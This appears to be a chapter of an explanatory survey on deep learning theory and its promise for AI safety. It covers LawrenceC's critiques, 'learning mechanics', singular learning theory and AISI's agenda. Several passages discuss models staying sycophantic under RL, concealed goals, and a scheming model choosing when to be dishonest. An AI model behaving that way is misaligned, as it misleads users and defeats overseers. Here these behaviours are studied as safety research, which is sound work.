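Accuracy can vary much more between copies of the same model on unfamiliar inputs than on ordinary tests. In 2020, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. On sentence pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

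RL runs can also diverge in this way. Harris and colleagues repeated their addition experiment with nine random seeds. In six runs, the model learned to adjust its honesty to the description of the evaluator, while in the other three it stayed sycophantic. This comes closer to what the book describes, because the same training procedure led to different dispositions. But the experiment covers only one narrow task, and the three sycophantic runs may not have moved away from their initial behavior.

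A proper test would repeat pretraining and RL many times and compare the models' choices in situations that neither stage covered. Researchers could use Brown and Young's mazes to measure such choices, but Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals.

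## Why do researchers disagree about the theory's promise?

Nobody can yet use deep learning theory to estimate how likely a model is to scheme. Researchers disagree about whether more work would change that, and about how much the theory has achieved even on easier questions.

The most ambitious case for the theory is *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, an April 2026 paper by Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors. The user LawrenceC posted a sceptical *Quick Paper Review* (2026) of it on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, then partly withdrew the criticism a few days later.

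### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", by analogy with branches of physics such as statistical mechanics. It should start from the equations of training and predict measurable quantities. They focus mainly on totals and averages over many weights and examples, and they prefer accurate predictions of the typical case to worst-case guarantees.

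A conservation law illustrates what they have in mind. In the two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x with correct answer s·x, very small training steps change w₁² and w₂² at the same rate, 2w₁w₂(s − w₁w₂), so their difference stays constant. With a finite learning rate η, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − η²r², where r is the remaining error s − w₁w₂. At η = 0.1 and r = 1, it shrinks by 1%. The law is exact in the limit, and we can calculate how far real training departs from it. Such laws come from symmetries (here, doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the function unchanged), and Simon and colleagues report that similar laws hold in nonlinear networks, including for the attention matrices of transformers.

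Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence that a broader theory is coming. Earlier sections covered examples of four: solvable toy models, idealized limits, simple empirical laws, and rules for choosing settings such as the learning rate. The fifth is that very different systems often behave alike. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Language and vision models also develop more similar internal representations as they improve. Simon and colleagues argue that if many systems share a behaviour, its explanation should depend only on what those systems have in common, and should therefore be fairly simple.

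They add that how similar representations appear depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Other behaviour is much less regular. In the repeated pretraining runs described in the last section, models that differed only by chance often gave different answers to the same question.

Simon and colleagues also reply to the common objection that decades of work have produced no theory. They argue that deep learning's success is recent and that major sciences usually take several decades to develop. They accept that explaining a whole language model will take a long time, but think theories of its parts can be useful sooner. Their examples are rules for scaling the learning rate, optimizers inspired by theory, and methods that use the neural tangent kernel to estimate which training examples influenced an output.

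A harder objection is that people care about a model's high-level behaviour, which a theory of weights and gradients may never explain. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the algorithms inside trained networks, to biology. They compare the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and concede that learning mechanics is the farthest of the three from such questions. They hope it will help indirectly, for instance by establishing when interpretability researchers can assume that a network represents each feature as a direction.

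### What went wrong with the older theory

Part of the scepticism comes from an earlier failure, which LawrenceC describes in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026). Until about 2016, theorists mostly tried to prove generalization bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. The bounds relied on the network being able to learn only a limited range of functions, which made a good fit to the training data unlikely to be luck.

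Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in 2016 by giving random labels to the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, and took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true labels. On new images they did no better than guessing, so the gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 percentage points. Because the architecture and training algorithm were the same as with true labels, any bound on this gap that depends only on those two must allow 90 points in both cases, so it can't explain why networks trained on true labels do well.

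Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so about 103,000 weights are enough. Successful image classifiers of the time had tens of millions.

Learning mechanics avoids the problem by following how a network trains on particular data. But LawrenceC complains that academics responded to the failure of the old theory by lowering their ambitions too far. LawrenceC thinks an ambitious new theory should either offer a clear insight that the old one lacked, as relativity and quantum mechanics did in physics, or produce interesting experimental results.

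### Does explaining known facts count?

LawrenceC argues in a review that theorists have mostly explained facts that experimenters had already found. Neural collapse is an example. In 2020, researchers found that image classifiers trained for long enough represent all images of a class almost identically and space the classes evenly, so that with four classes, the class averages form a regular tetrahedron. Theorists explained this arrangement a year later.

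An explanation that relies on every point being the same distance from every other may not extend to language models. That arrangement needs almost as many dimensions as points, so the roughly 160,000 tokens in Kimi K3's vocabulary can't form it in a space of 7,168 dimensions.

A theory's explanation of a known fact is more impressive if the theory then gives the right answer in a new case. In SGD, doubling both the batch size B and the learning rate η leaves training nearly unchanged if the total number of examples stays the same. Engineers used this as a rule of thumb, and theorists explained it by treating training as a noisy continuous path. For a fixed number of examples, the number of steps is proportional to 1/B, so the total movement along the average gradient is proportional to η/B. The typical size of the accumulated noise is also proportional to η/B, so training stays about the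 same when that ratio is held fixed.

Theorists then extended the argument to optimizers such as Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size. If noise dominates the gradient, that size is proportional to 1/√B, where B is the batch size, so the step along the average gradient grows in proportion to √B. To compensate, the learning rate η should change so that η/√B stays fixed. If the batch size is quadrupled, the learning rate should quadruple for SGD but only double for Adam. The SGD rule was already known to work, but the Adam rule could still have been wrong.

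Some of the results in earlier sections also went beyond known facts. Cohen and colleagues predicted the size of the oscillations at the edge of stability, and Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the slope of a loss curve from the statistics of text. Experimenters had discovered both phenomena first, so LawrenceC's criticism is fair about who found them but less fair about predicting their numerical details.

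In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026), LawrenceC conceded part of this. LawrenceC had thought of muP, the method for reusing a small model's learning rate on a large one, as mainly the achievement of one brilliant researcher, Greg Yang, but learned from further reading that Yang had built on earlier studies of how signals pass through random networks, and on the infinite-width limit that allows feature learning. At least one tradition had therefore made steady progress and confirmed predictions, although Kosson and colleagues found that muP's central assumption holds only early in training. LawrenceC still doubts that theorists are close to explaining why large networks generalize, why some architectures work better, or which features a network will learn.

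Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on this kind of infinite-width theory, objected to LawrenceC's pessimism with an analogy. Physicists before the Second World War who wanted to know whether the sun would destroy the earth would have had approximate rules, a good account of the hydrogen atom and some useful limits, but none of these fully explained the sun. In his view, abandoning this work would still have been a mistake, because a much better theory grew out of it.

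LawrenceC replied that these physicists already understood a lot about the sun. They knew that it contained hydrogen and helium, and that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than one helium nucleus, which suggested a source for its energy. By the mid-1930s, they had also identified white dwarfs and neutron stars as possible remnants of stars. Deep learning theorists have scaling laws, which resemble the statistical patterns astronomers had found among stars, but they have only rudimentary ideas about how gradient descent produces capable models.

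LawrenceC thinks Lord Kelvin's estimate of the sun's age is a better comparison for the old learning theory. In the nineteenth century, Kelvin calculated that the sun was only about 20 million years old because he didn't know about nuclear energy. More work on classical mechanics wouldn't have corrected the error. Both analogies are hard to apply because we recognize a missing ingredient only after someone has found it.

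### Is usefulness the right test?

LawrenceC's other main criticism is that the theory has given practitioners little beyond rules for scaling settings such as the learning rate. Engineers told LawrenceC that academic theory hadn't helped them with language models, but that can't be true everywhere, since several developers have published recipes that use muP.

The criticism applies more to elaborate mathematics than to toy models. LawrenceC argues that toy models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, have been more productive than the rest of deep learning theory. They led to sparse autoencoders, which are tools meant to separate a model's overlapping features. At least one frontier developer uses variants of these tools in production.

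Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, also want research on such phenomena to serve practical progress in the wider field. Simon and colleagues agree that a mature theory must be useful, and their goals include less trial and error, better-designed datasets and firmer foundations for AI safety. But they advise young researchers not to add an engineering benefit to every paper, because this tends to dilute the science without changing practice. So the dispute is largely about how long to wait before judging the theory by its practical usefulness.

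A theory can also be useful to developers without being useful for safety. When a reader commented that muP seemed unlikely to lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, LawrenceC agreed. A better learning rate makes training cheaper, but it doesn't help anyone check what a model has learned.

For that, LawrenceC would want a theory that could identify the algorithm inside a particular network and support a rigorous audit, and learning mechanics isn't meant to provide one. Vaintrob thinks theory can get closer to algorithms than this suggests. He says the infinite-width theory with feature learning reproduces the algorithm that small networks learn for modular addition, but the version with frozen features does not. He also mentions unpublished work with a colleague on when a network can learn any mechanism that a small circuit could carry out. So far, that work covers only Bayesian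 learning, and the network might still learn a different mechanism.

### Is the missing piece a theory of data?

A commenter on LawrenceC's review drew a different conclusion from the same record. The commenter argued that theories of the learning process are now sophisticated but hardly connect with frontier models, which suggests that most of what we want to explain comes from the data. Similarly, in the commenter's view, a better theory of neurons would help us see how much of the brain's complexity lies in its larger organization.

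The commenter gave an example of what a theory of data would need to explain. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine. But if we had only a black-box loss function for each task, we wouldn't know how to tell which two were similar. Without a way to tell, it is hard to predict which abilities will improve together.

LawrenceC made three replies:

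- The failure of today's theory adds little evidence, because the random-label experiment had already shown in 2016 that any explanation of generalization must refer to the data or to the function being learned.
- The useful insights didn't need such sophisticated mathematics.
- If theories of learning haven't been useful, it isn't clear why a theory of data would be, or why a satisfying explanation must exist at all.

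LawrenceC also pointed out that generalization depends on the learner as well as the data, because a rock doesn't generalize however much data we show it.

Simon and colleagues want both theories. They suspect that a model learns mostly from a few statistics of its data, and they list finding these statistics as an open problem. The best support for this approach so far comes from Cagnetta and colleagues, who needed only two properties of a text to predict how loss falls with more data. But their result concerns loss and tiny datasets.

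The data can't be the whole explanation either. Trained on the same examples, Dragutinović and colleagues' small networks learned a shared rule with SGD but not with Muon. In Harris and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, all nine runs used the same training procedure, but the model became more honest in only six. Predicting either result would require both a theory of data and a theory of learning.

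### What safety researchers want from theory

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) hopes theory will do much more than improve learning rates. Its *Learning Theory* agenda describes a theory that could forecast when a model is likely to develop scheming tendencies, or which learning-rate schedule would push it toward harmful behaviour. Developers could then intervene before paying for the training run and before the model did any harm.

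Most of the agenda consists of open questions. The results from earlier sections answer a few of them in part:

| Question on AISI's agenda | Closest result so far |
|---|---|
| Which optimizers favour helpful over deceptive behaviour? | SGD and Muon can learn different rules from the same data, but only very small networks on artificial tasks have shown this |
| Can the local learning coefficient predict changes in honesty? | Researchers have matched its changes to known stages of learning, but only after training |
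| Which change to the training data would produce a chosen change in behaviour? | Reweighting the data reduced a reward model's bias toward elaborate answers, but made it less accurate on other comparisons |
| Can some measurable statistic reveal a concealed goal? | Adding noise to the weights did not reliably separate misaligned models from aligned ones |

AISI acknowledges that theorists can predict little about how language models fail on unfamiliar inputs, and describes most explanations of these failures as "post-hoc stories". It asks for the simplest toy setting in which such a failure would be the most likely outcome of training. It also wants researchers to list the ways real training differs from theoretical models, such as its use of momentum and normalization, and find out which differences matter.

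Even if Simon and colleagues succeed completely, they may not give AISI what it needs. Their theory is about averages, and AISI warns that arguments from average behaviour give little assurance if an attacker can steer a model into a rare, unsafe state. If we could prove that a model acts honestly in 99.99% of cases, about 100 of every million decisions would still be dishonest. That might be tolerable if the errors were random, but a scheming model would choose when to be dishonest, so those 100 decisions could be the ones that matter most.

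Supporters of singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the shape of the loss around its weights, have ambitions similar to AISI's. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares today's AI to early steam engines, which people built before they had the science to prevent disasters. He considers data the most important means of control because he sees every practical alignment technique as an ordinary training method with different data. He hopes the theory will help developers choose the right data and eventually control a model's abilities precisely. The reward-model experiment in the table is a modest step in that direction.

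*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues that classical learning theory has the wrong assumptions, limits, metrics and objectives, so a useful theory will probably have to build on singular learning theory. Simon and colleagues instead see researchers in singular learning theory as pursuing the same goal as they are, with different tools.

But singular learning theory also relies on a disputed limit. In the comments on LawrenceC's second post, one critic objected that the theory's main formulas apply as the number of examples n grows very large, while generalization is about guessing correctly from few examples. The free energy from the section on simplicity, nL + λ log n, leaves out smaller terms. Suppose two solutions fit equally well, and one has a λ lower by 1 but an omitted constant higher by 10. The solution with the lower λ has the lower free energy only once log n exceeds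 10, at about 22,000 examples. The critic suspects that networks usually start to learn the right solution when n is still too small for the λ term to determine the outcome.

A defender of the theory replied that mathematicians and physicists often use such approximations successfully, and that experiments have to show where they work. The theory shows that very large models needn't generalize badly under Bayesian learning, but the defender agreed that it doesn't yet explain why networks trained with SGD generalize.

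### Will AI systems do this research first?

Some sceptics think AI systems will figure out how deep learning works before people do, so people have little reason to try. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful and that AI is unlikely to solve the problem on its own. They expect the breakthroughs to come from people working with AI. LawrenceC found this their weakest reply, mainly because of doubts about how useful the theory is today.

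Simon and colleagues wrote their paper in April 2026. In October, The Standard reported that AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which shows that AI can produce major theoretical results. Developing a theory of deep learning is a somewhat different task, because someone has to decide which quantities are worth predicting and whether an explanation fits real models. But Simon and colleagues emphasize that researchers can record everything that happens in a network and easily repeat experiments, and these conditions suit AI researchers at least as well as human ones.

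Their best argument for human involvement is that people will need a theory they can understand in order to check AI systems, unless we trust those systems to police themselves. An AI-written theory could also serve this purpose if people could follow it, or at least test its predictions on models whose behaviour they already knew.

The theory may still come too late. Simon and colleagues expect theorists to solve their ten main open problems within the next decade, but none of the ten is about predicting a model's goals. Developers may well train the models that AISI worries about before the decade ends.
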